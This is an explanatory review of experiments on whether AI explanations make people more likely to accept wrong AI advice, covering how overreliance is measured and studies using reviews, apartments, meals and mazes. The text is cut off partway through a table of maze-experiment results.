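# Do AI explanations make people accept wrong AI advice? The experimental evidence

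## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. It can happen wherever an AI proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice, such as when a doctor considers a suggested diagnosis, a judge reads a risk score before ruling on bail, or a programmer keeps or discards generated code. Organizations give a person the final choice largely in the hope that the person will catch the AI's mistakes, but people often miss them. One proposed remedy is to accompany the recommendation with an explanation, which can be anything from a few highlighted words to a page of argument.

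Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, date the surge of experiments on AI advice to around 2020. Psychologists had long studied how a "judge" uses suggestions from a human "advisor", and the newer experiments replaced the human advisor with an AI.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. Early research dealt mainly with aircraft cockpits, where a pilot may act on a false alarm or fail to notice a fault that the system has missed. Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance, the behavior that experimenters count.

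### The standard experiment

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI makes a recommendation about a single case, possibly with an explanation. A person then makes the final decision using the details of the case and what the AI supplied.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to study how people judge used-car prices. Each of the 240 participants reviewed 16 German listings with photographs, technical details and an asking price. They also saw the AI's verdict on each listing, either "reasonable" or "overpriced", and half of them read a short argument for it. Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Three car experts had decided the correct answers in advance, and the researchers assembled a pool of listings on which the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

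That last step makes overreliance measurable, because the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of them people accept. In ordinary work, nobody knows which ones are wrong at the time of the decision.

Researchers test several kinds of explanation. Feature highlighting marks the words, pixels or variables that most influenced the AI's output. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in ordinary language, as in the used-car experiment. Some researchers show similar past cases, or describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. With language models, the explanation can also be a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model produces before its answer. None of these is necessarily a true account of how the AI arrived at its output. Many highlighting methods only approximate the workings of the underlying model, and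 a reasoning trace may not reflect them either.

According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), the hope behind AI explanations is that a person who sees a bad one will look harder at the answer and be less likely to accept it. This can happen. For example, if an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights part of the scan outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

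Fok and Weld give two reasons to expect such luck to be rare. First, an AI can be wrong for a credible reason. In their example, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so only someone who reads to the end will find the mistake. Second, a bad explanation can accompany a right answer, and a person who judges the answer by its explanation will then reject good advice. Much depends on how much time and effort a person needs to check whether the recommendation is right.

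### The four outcomes

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it. Vasconcelos and colleagues label the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The natural measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Counting those acceptances as a share of all decisions can make overreliance look small when the AI is usually right. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted about 56% of wrong recommendations, but these acceptances made up only 14% of all decisions because just a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

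Overreliance in this sense is a behavior, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, while trust is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still accept its answer to save time. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people accept wrong advice.

Participants can agree with an AI's wrong advice without being influenced by it. Someone who would have mistakenly called the car overpriced anyway is still counted as overrelying if the AI makes the same mistake. To address this, many researchers ask for an answer both before and after showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step design and four used a one-step design (some papers contained both). The first answer lets researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased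 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, counts it only when a person starts with the correct answer and drops it for wrong advice.

One drawback of the two-step design is that people may cling to an answer they have already given. Another is that in many real settings, nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Researchers therefore still use both designs, and "overreliance" can mean different things in different experiments. For example, if a person answers wrongly, sees AI advice that gives the same wrong answer, and doesn't change it, the case counts as overreliance in the table above but not under the narrower definition.

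In a third usage, people overrely when they accept a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. Comparing these shares reveals little about individual mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on seven. A person who accepts seven recommendations has, by this standard, exactly the right level of reliance. If those are the seven right ones, the person gets 100% of the decisions right. If the person accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones, that falls to 40%.

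Fok and Weld raise a more basic objection, that the four-outcome definition judges a decision by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the AI is acting sensibly, but if the AI happens to be wrong, the definition counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This seems correct as advice on how to behave. The outcome-based count is still useful for comparing two groups who face the same cases, because bad luck affects both equally.

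All of these measures are harder to apply to language models. A long answer can be partly right, and a user may accept one paragraph and reject the next, or be influenced over several turns of conversation without ever accepting a specific piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few experiments on reliance on language models had mostly been limited to true-or-false judgments of factual statements.

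### What to compare with what

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same recommendations without it, known as the recommendation-only condition. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the mistakes people would have made unaided are about equally common in both, so a difference in how often they accept wrong advice is due to the explanation. A comparison with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice, and the advice alone may account for the entire improvement.

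A no-AI group is still worth having. In a yes-or-no task, accepting wrong advice is the same as giving the wrong answer. If participants accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and people working alone get 30% of the same cases wrong, the AI's influence accounts for roughly ten points of the 40. Researchers need a no-AI group to estimate that influence, and also to establish complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All the participants in the used-car experiment had AI advice, so its data can't show how well they would have done without it.

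Some researchers add a group that sees a confidence score, a number estimating how likely the AI's answer is to be correct. A score is quick to read and easy to display, so if people do as well with it as with highlighted words or a written argument, there is little reason to use the more elaborate explanation.

The last design choice is how accurate the AI should be. In many early experiments, it was far more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which popularized matching the AI's accuracy to the participants', lists several of these experiments. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice. With a gap that large, anything that makes people accept more advice will raise their scores, even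 an explanation with no useful content.

A very accurate AI also leaves little room for a person to contribute. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts fewer than 80% of its recommendations must do worse than the AI alone, no matter which ones they reject. Out of 100 recommendations, only ten are wrong, so someone who rejects more than 20 loses more than ten right answers and can correct at most ten wrong ones.

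When the AI is only as accurate as the participants, they can't raise their scores simply by accepting all its advice. This makes the experiment less realistic, since many people now work with systems that outperform them. A matched experiment is a good test of whether an explanation helps people spot errors, but it doesn't directly measure how the same explanation would affect overall accuracy with a much better AI, though that can be worked out from the results with a little algebra.

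### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, participants make yes-or-no decisions with AI advice. One group sees only the AI's recommendations and accepts 85% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A second group also sees explanations and accepts 90% of the correct recommendations and 55% of the wrong ones.

In a yes-or-no task there are two ways to end up with a correct decision: accept right advice or reject wrong advice. If the AI is right with probability p, then

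team accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy is 80% without the explanation (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60) and 81% with it (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.45). If the AI is right half the time and participants behave the same way, the explanation lowers accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
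|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 55% |
| Team accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 80% | 81% |
| Team accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The explanation is the same and so are the people, and yet it looks mildly helpful in one experiment and plainly harmful in the other. Subtracting one accuracy from the other shows why. The explanation adds 5 points on right advice, which count with weight p, and costs 15 points on wrong advice, which count with weight 1 − p. In general, accuracy rises only if

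p × (gain on right advice) > (1 − p) × (loss on wrong advice).

Here that means 5p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.75. Experimenters will therefore report that explanations improve decisions if they happen to use an AI with p above 0.75, and that explanations worsen decisions if p is below 0.75.

So overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 81%, while the share of the AI's errors that people accepted rose from 40% to 55%. That may be an acceptable trade if all mistakes are equally serious, but it is a bad one if the AI's rare errors are the most serious, and overall accuracy doesn't show which is the case. The team's accuracy was also higher than the AI's own 80%, so the team may have achieved complementary performance while catching fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

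Teams can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. A different explanation might leave acceptance of right advice at 85% and cut acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 35%. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, this team also scores 81%. Its participants have become slightly better at noticing errors, while those in the other group have mostly become more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

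### Accepting more, or telling apart better

A general rise in acceptance is different from a gain in discrimination, which is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The simplest measure of discrimination is the acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the rate for wrong ones. In the invented example, this gap shrinks from 45 points (85 minus 40) to 35 (90 minus 55).

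The gap is a slightly crude measure, because acceptance of right advice has less room to rise when it is already high. A standard correction is d′, an index from signal detection theory. It converts each acceptance rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and takes the difference. In the example, d′ falls from 1.29 to 1.16, so people got somewhat worse at telling right advice from wrong. If the explanation had only made them readier to accept advice, d′ would have stayed the same, and the rise from 85% to 90% on right advice would have come with a rise from 40% to about 50% on wrong advice, instead of to 55%. Even that smaller rise on wrong advice would lower overall accuracy for any AI that is right less than two-thirds of the time.

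When Mishra and colleagues added written rationales to the used-car verdicts, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about three points. This doesn't show that the rationales helped people judge the advice, because the researchers found no sign that the effect on acceptance differed between right and wrong recommendations. When an AI is right 75% of the time, a one-point rise in acceptance of right advice offsets a three-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice, so accuracy can improve even if people just accept all advice more often.

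In the same experiment's second treatment, participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, next to the overall one. Acceptance of right advice rose by 4.9 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 6.1. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Under the break-even rule, the same changes in acceptance would lower accuracy with any AI that is right less than about 55% of the time. This assumes the acceptance rates would stay fixed, which they probably would not, since people tend to rely less on a system they find unreliable.

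Estimates of overreliance are also noisy because they use only the decisions where the AI's advice was wrong. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right on three-quarters of the trials, so only about 960 of the 3,840 decisions involved wrong advice. When a study finds "no detectable change" in how often people catch errors, there could still be a moderate increase or decrease.

The participants also did worse than the AI in every group, scoring between 62% and 67% against its 75%. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which is the most they could have overrelied. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, see a contradiction in results of this kind. A team that does worse than its AI appears to follow the AI too little, yet in some of the experiments they discuss, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong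 advice, which is following the AI too much by the usual definition.

One method splits the gap between a participant's score and the best achievable score into two losses. It compares the participant with two ideal decision-makers. The first knows the participant's own answer and the AI's, and always picks the one more likely to be right given everything visible in the case. The second must side with the AI exactly as often as the participant does when the two answers differ, but chooses the best cases in which to do so. The difference in score between the first ideal and the second is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The difference between the second ideal and the participant is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases, called discrimination loss.

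The method only works in experiments where people give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. In those experiments, the results can help in choosing a remedy. People who side with the AI too often overall may only need to learn how often it is wrong. Knowing the error rate won't help people who side with it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, because they need help with each individual case.

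## Crowdsourced experiments with highlighted words and written arguments

Much of the early evidence on explanations comes from crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for small payments on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them, which helps in studying the few decisions on which the AI is wrong. Most of these experiments appeared between 2018 and 2021 and used simple statistical models or text classifiers, which were far less capable than today's language models. They matter now mainly because they introduced the idea that an explanation can persuade people to accept an answer without helping them judge it.

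### Fake reviews, apartments and incomes

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, mentioned earlier, people made more accurate decisions when they saw highlighted words and other explanations. The AI was far more accurate than they were, so they would have scored higher just by following it more often. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reexamined the published results and noticed that the explanations had increased acceptance of wrong advice as well as right advice.

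In one experiment, crowdworkers guessed whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction, and then chose between the two. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants on their own were right 63% of the time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers hoped that a chart with no long bars would show people that a prediction was uncertain, but the chart made no detectable difference to how often people switched to the AI's answer. Participants who saw a plain confidence score did switch more often when the AI's confidence was high. However, each group had only nine people. An experiment that small would miss all but a very large effect, so this is weak evidence that explanations do nothing.

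Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four much larger experiments, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. All of them saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's simple formula, which added a fixed amount for each square foot, each bathroom and so on. Unlike most highlighting, the formula described the model completely and accurately.

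On ordinary apartments, people who could see a simple model's formula followed its estimates no more closely than people who used a more complex model as a black box. On unusual apartments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't, even though they could have spotted the problem from the $350,000 figure. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

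The other two experiments help to explain why. In one, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them do worse. In the other, some participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again if they got no warning, but about as well as everyone else if they got one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably overloaded people, who then failed to notice how strange the apartment was.

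Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common types of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land. They tested whether each type helped people understand the AI, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. The results depended heavily on how much people knew about the task. When people knew little, many of the explanations did not help in any of these ways.

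### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

By 2021, the fake-review and apartment experiments had found that explanations drew people toward wrong advice, the income experiment had found no effect in a very small sample, and Wang and Yin's results varied with the task. There had not yet been a large experiment in which the AI was no better than the people it advised.

Bansal and colleagues ran a crowdsourced experiment with 1,626 participants and three tasks. In two of them, participants read 50 reviews, of beers or of books, and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third task had 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers picked reviews on which their AI scored 84% and LSAT questions on which it scored 65%. In pilot tests, people working without the AI scored 87% on the beer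 reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. On the review tasks they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

There were about 100 people in each group. One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups saw the answer, the score and an explanation, which took one of three forms:

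- A one-answer explanation gave the case for the AI's answer only. On reviews, this meant highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI in that direction.
- A two-answer explanation also gave the case for the next most likely answer. If the AI called a review positive, participants would see the most negative words highlighted too, in a different color.
- An adaptive explanation showed one side when the AI was confident and both sides when it was less sure. On the reviews, the dividing line was a confidence of about 89%.

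Bansal and colleagues developed the adaptive version after a pilot study on beer reviews. In the pilot, one-answer explanations helped slightly when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Two-answer explanations had the same effects, but weaker. They hoped the adaptive version would combine the strengths of both.

Participants in the pilot had also complained that the highlights made little sense. For the main study, one of the researchers therefore chose phrases by hand for a second version of the adaptive explanations, to test whether better highlights would help. No software of the time could produce sensible arguments for the LSAT questions, so a researcher wrote all of them. For correct answers, the researcher condensed the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. The book didn't explain wrong answers, so the researcher invented supporting arguments for them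 in the same tone and length.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 0.82 and the AI alone scored 0.84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 0.89, higher than either alone. Those who also saw one-answer explanations scored 0.88, a difference well within chance. On the other two tasks, working with the AI also helped, and adding an explanation to the confidence score again made no significant difference to accuracy. The two-answer explanations, the adaptive explanations and the phrases chosen by hand did no better.

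This overall result combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, one-answer explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. People had become more willing to accept its advice in general. The comparison is demanding because the group without explanations still saw a confidence score, which is a clue to when the AI might be wrong. No group saw the AI's answer alone, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a confidence score.

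The evidence about wrong advice also comes from few cases. The AI was 84% accurate on the 50 reviews in each of the two review tasks, which means eight mistakes per task, and 65% accurate on the 20 questions in the other task, which means seven. Everyone doing a given task saw the same mistakes, so the whole study contains only 23. With hundreds of participants, the study gives a good estimate of how people responded to those 23 mistakes, but not of how they would have responded to others.

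Participants' comments suggest how highlighting could mislead them. Among those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analyzed, 42% mentioned using the explanations. Only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% used the highlights to skim the text. A reader who skimmed this way would miss the verdict at the end of Fok and Weld's film review.

As intended, the adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure. But this didn't make them significantly more accurate, because the AI was usually right even then. In each set, it was right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was least confident about, so someone who became more suspicious of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones. To become more accurate, people had to work out which seven were wrong, and a second set of highlights may not have helped them do that.

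People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much they helped. On beer reviews, 53% of participants called the hand-picked adaptive explanations useful, against 38% for the AI's own, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared ordinary explanations with interactive ones, which let people change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. On two of three tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to find the AI useful, but they accepted its wrong predictions about as often as people with ordinary explanations did.

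### The exception: book reviews

On book reviews, one-answer explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Most people working alone got those reviews right. After watching the AI fail on obvious cases, participants may have learned to rely on it less, even when it offered a persuasive explanation. Their comments fit this account. About 30% of those on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. One participant tried following the advice for a few rounds and gave up after two mistakes.

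This explains why people resisted bad advice about books, but it doesn't fully explain why highlights helped, because the confidence-only group saw the same obvious mistakes and got the same feedback. Perhaps the highlights worked as their designers had hoped, and people saw that a few words of praise were a poor reason to call a plainly hostile review positive. The effect may also be noise, since each person saw only eight wrong recommendations and an improvement of 5% amounts to less than half a review per person.

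In either case, how well people could do the task without help seems to have mattered. In a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues focus on how people weigh their own intuition against the AI's information when deciding whether to override it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two older experiments, one on the sentiment of reviews and the other on deceptive text, and finds that the tasks differed greatly in how much explanations added to what people could do without them. On deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions.

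### Explained advice about meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a much larger effect of wrong advice, though it used a different comparison. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. The researchers analyzed the answers of 199 people.

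The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. For instance, it might miss the potatoes on a plate and suggest replacing the carrots.

In the basic explanation condition, participants saw the ingredients that the AI had recognized and four suggested substitutes, each with an estimate of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste. A second condition added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Results in the two were similar, and the researchers pooled them. (They designed the experiment mainly to test cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance.)

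| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% |
| Questions on which the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% |

Explained advice made people more accurate overall, but their success rate on questions the AI got wrong fell from about one in two to one in twelve. On those questions, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 64% of the time and chose another wrong ingredient 27% of the time. The assistance raised accuracy by about 32 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 41 points when the advice was wrong. By the break-even rule from the used-car discussion, it therefore raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 56% of the time.

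These results show that wrong advice with an explanation can do great harm compared with no advice. The experiment had no group that received the recommendation without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation.

The explanation was also poorly suited to catching this kind of mistake. Its carbohydrate and flavor figures described the substitute, but the mistake was in choosing which ingredient to replace. The most direct clue was that the AI's list of recognized ingredients left one out. To notice this, a person had to compare the list with the photograph, which meant redoing much of the task.

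In a pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 people each decided on 12 loan applications, with an AI that was right about eight of them. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations. Those who also saw how much weight the AI gave to each kind of information, such as income or credit score, accepted 62.5%. The weights were the same for every applicant, so they could not have helped anyone tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

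A third group saw how much money the AI expected a lender to make or lose on the loan, and accepted 70.9% of wrong recommendations. Most of the increase over the recommendation-only group came from cases with a predicted loss, where people tended to follow the advice not to lend. The increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it is at most a hint that some types of explanation persuade people more than others.

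### Trust, responsibility and anchoring

Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers because judging each explanation on its merits takes more effort than most people are willing to spend. People instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and offering any reasons at all improves that impression. A result from Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment fits this well. Jakubik and colleagues note that participants followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, even if the explanations contained random content. Random content can't help anyone judge an answer, so its effect must have come from the appearance of an explanation.

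In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure the role of trust directly. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation. The original AI was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time in the experiment. Participants received no feedback. The main outcome was how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong recommendation, which is the narrower definition of overreliance.

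After the task, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the result. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these ratings. Among people with the same levels of trust and the same views on responsibility, those who found the AI's reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both of these were associated with more harmful switches. The indirect effect was +0.211 through trust and +0.217 through responsibility. The three effects add up to +0.173, so overall, greater perceived clarity was associated with more overreliance.

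This would help explain why experiments disagree, since the balance between the effects could differ between tasks. But the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, and everything else in the model comes from a questionnaire completed afterwards. People might have reported trusting the AI because they had often sided with it. The ratings for clarity and trust were also closely correlated (0.77), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The protective effect of clearer reasoning appears only after adjustment for trust and responsibility. Before that adjustment, people who found the reasoning clearer made slightly more harmful switches.

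The explanations themselves made little difference. The correlation reported in the paper implies that people who saw them made about 1.14 harmful switches each, compared with 0.85 for people who didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in seven. The experiment therefore suggests a plausible way that explanations might increase overreliance, but provides only weak evidence that these explanations did.

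Explanations don't always make people more confident in their decisions either. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants who had AI advice were slightly more confident than those without it, but adding explanations didn't raise confidence further. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, participants' confidence rose as they saw first the AI's answer and then explanations. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanations, so any extra confidence from the explanations was unwarranted.

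Another proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. In the apartment experiments, people who had a model's estimate did worse on a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms than people who had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the inflated estimate anchored them. Bansal and colleagues raise the same concern about their review tasks, in which participants saw the AI's answer and highlights before they could think for themselves.

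An AI's answer can anchor people with or without an explanation, so anchoring better explains why wrong advice misleads people than why it misleads them more when it comes with reasons. For that, the explanation would have to strengthen the anchor, which highlights might do by steering readers toward the words that support the AI's answer. But a stronger anchor can't fully explain the effect. On the LSAT task, the AI's answer and argument appeared in a separate panel, and more participants used them to check an answer they had already reached, but arguments for wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

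## Experiments that vary how hard an explanation is to check

Many of the explanations in the crowdsourced experiments were hard to check, or revealed little about whether the answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was why the explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. They proposed that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. To test this, they ran five online experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI.

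### Effort and reward

A person who receives an AI recommendation can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation, if there is one, to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioral economics the idea that people weigh the effort of each option against what they could gain, often without being aware of it. They note, for example, that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

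They state this account in words, but a simplified version fits on one line. Suppose a right answer earns a reward R, the AI is right with probability p, and checking costs effort worth c and always leads to the right answer. Accepting the advice earns p × R on average, and checking earns R − c. Checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × R > c.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also argues that a rational person won't check an answer when the effort outweighs the risk of accepting a wrong one. In one of the maze experiments, each right answer earned a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking adds at most 20% of the bonus on average, which is 0.2 cents or 10 cents. The usual pay in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. At that rate, checking is worthwhile for up to 0.6 seconds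 with the small bonus and 30 seconds with the large one.

Checking is also worth less as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 99% of the time, even the 50-cent bonus would justify only 1.5 seconds of checking.

An explanation can change this calculation by lowering c. According to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, what matters is how much effort checking takes compared with doing the task by hand. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".) If the two take about equally long, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was the problem in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, where checking the explanation saved little effort.

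### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of which was correct. The AI suggested an exit, and the participant made the final choice. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests.

The mazes came in three sizes: 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares. Six people first tried them without help, and the researchers kept only the small mazes that all six solved and the larger mazes that at least one of the six got wrong. Participants practiced with feedback, then did the main set of mazes without it. Those assigned to the two smaller sizes did 30 mazes, six with wrong advice, and those assigned to the largest size did 15, three with wrong advice.

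The explanation was the AI's proposed path to the exit. This path was valid when the AI was right and went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The first experiment had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50×50 mazes, but the path made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes.

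For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 170 more people and gave them the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). In both the 25×25 and the 50×50 mazes, these people accepted more wrong answers than those who had seen highlighted paths, and they did no better than people who saw no explanation. The words and the highlighting described the same path, so the difference must have come from how easily people could follow it. This is some of the best evidence for the role of effort, although the researchers recruited the two groups at different times instead of randomly assigning people to them. The written paths didn't increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more.

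An exploratory third experiment tested whether even more obvious explanations could eliminate overreliance in the 50×50 mazes. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it continued in blue on the other side of the wall. Overreliance was 0% in the blue-path group.

The fourth experiment tested the effect of rewards. Each of 114 people did half of their mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per right answer and half for $0.50. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Experiencing both bonuses may have made the larger one more motivating than it would have been alone.

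A bonus stands in for whatever makes a right answer valuable, but higher stakes don't guarantee more checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

The fifth experiment measured how much people value explanations. Each of 76 participants chose five times between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits, fell each time the person chose the explanation, and rose each time they turned it down. The gap between 100 credits and the offer after the fifth choice estimated how much pay the person would give up for the explanation.

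People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 ones. In the larger mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for a highlighted path than for a written one. This fits the account, since people paid most for the explanations that saved the most effort. But they might also have paid for highlighted paths because they made the task more pleasant, so the result doesn't show that people wanted them for catching mistakes.

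### How large the effects were

The main result for the 50×50 mazes is a coefficient of 1.74. The appendix lists the statistical models without naming the scale, but the numbers fit log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, a group that never accepts wrong advice produces a huge and very uncertain coefficient, as happened with the blue path. Some summaries of the paper wrongly report the main result as a drop of 1.74 percentage points, which would be a tiny effect. The scale can't be percentage points, because some of the paper's other intervals on the same scale extend beyond 150, and no percentage can fall by more than 100 points.

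The odds of accepting wrong advice are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. A coefficient of 1.74 means that these odds were about 5.7 times higher without the highlighted path. Under the model, a typical person who accepts 50% of wrong answers without the path would accept about 15% with it, and a person who accepts 80% without it would accept about 41%. The paper shows the groups' actual rates in charts, and the only one given in its text is the 0% for the blue path.

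The table converts the main coefficients into odds.

| Comparison | Coefficient | How many times higher the odds of overreliance were (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only vs. highlighted path, 10×10 | 0.16 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Answer only vs. highlighted path, 25×25 | 0.92 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
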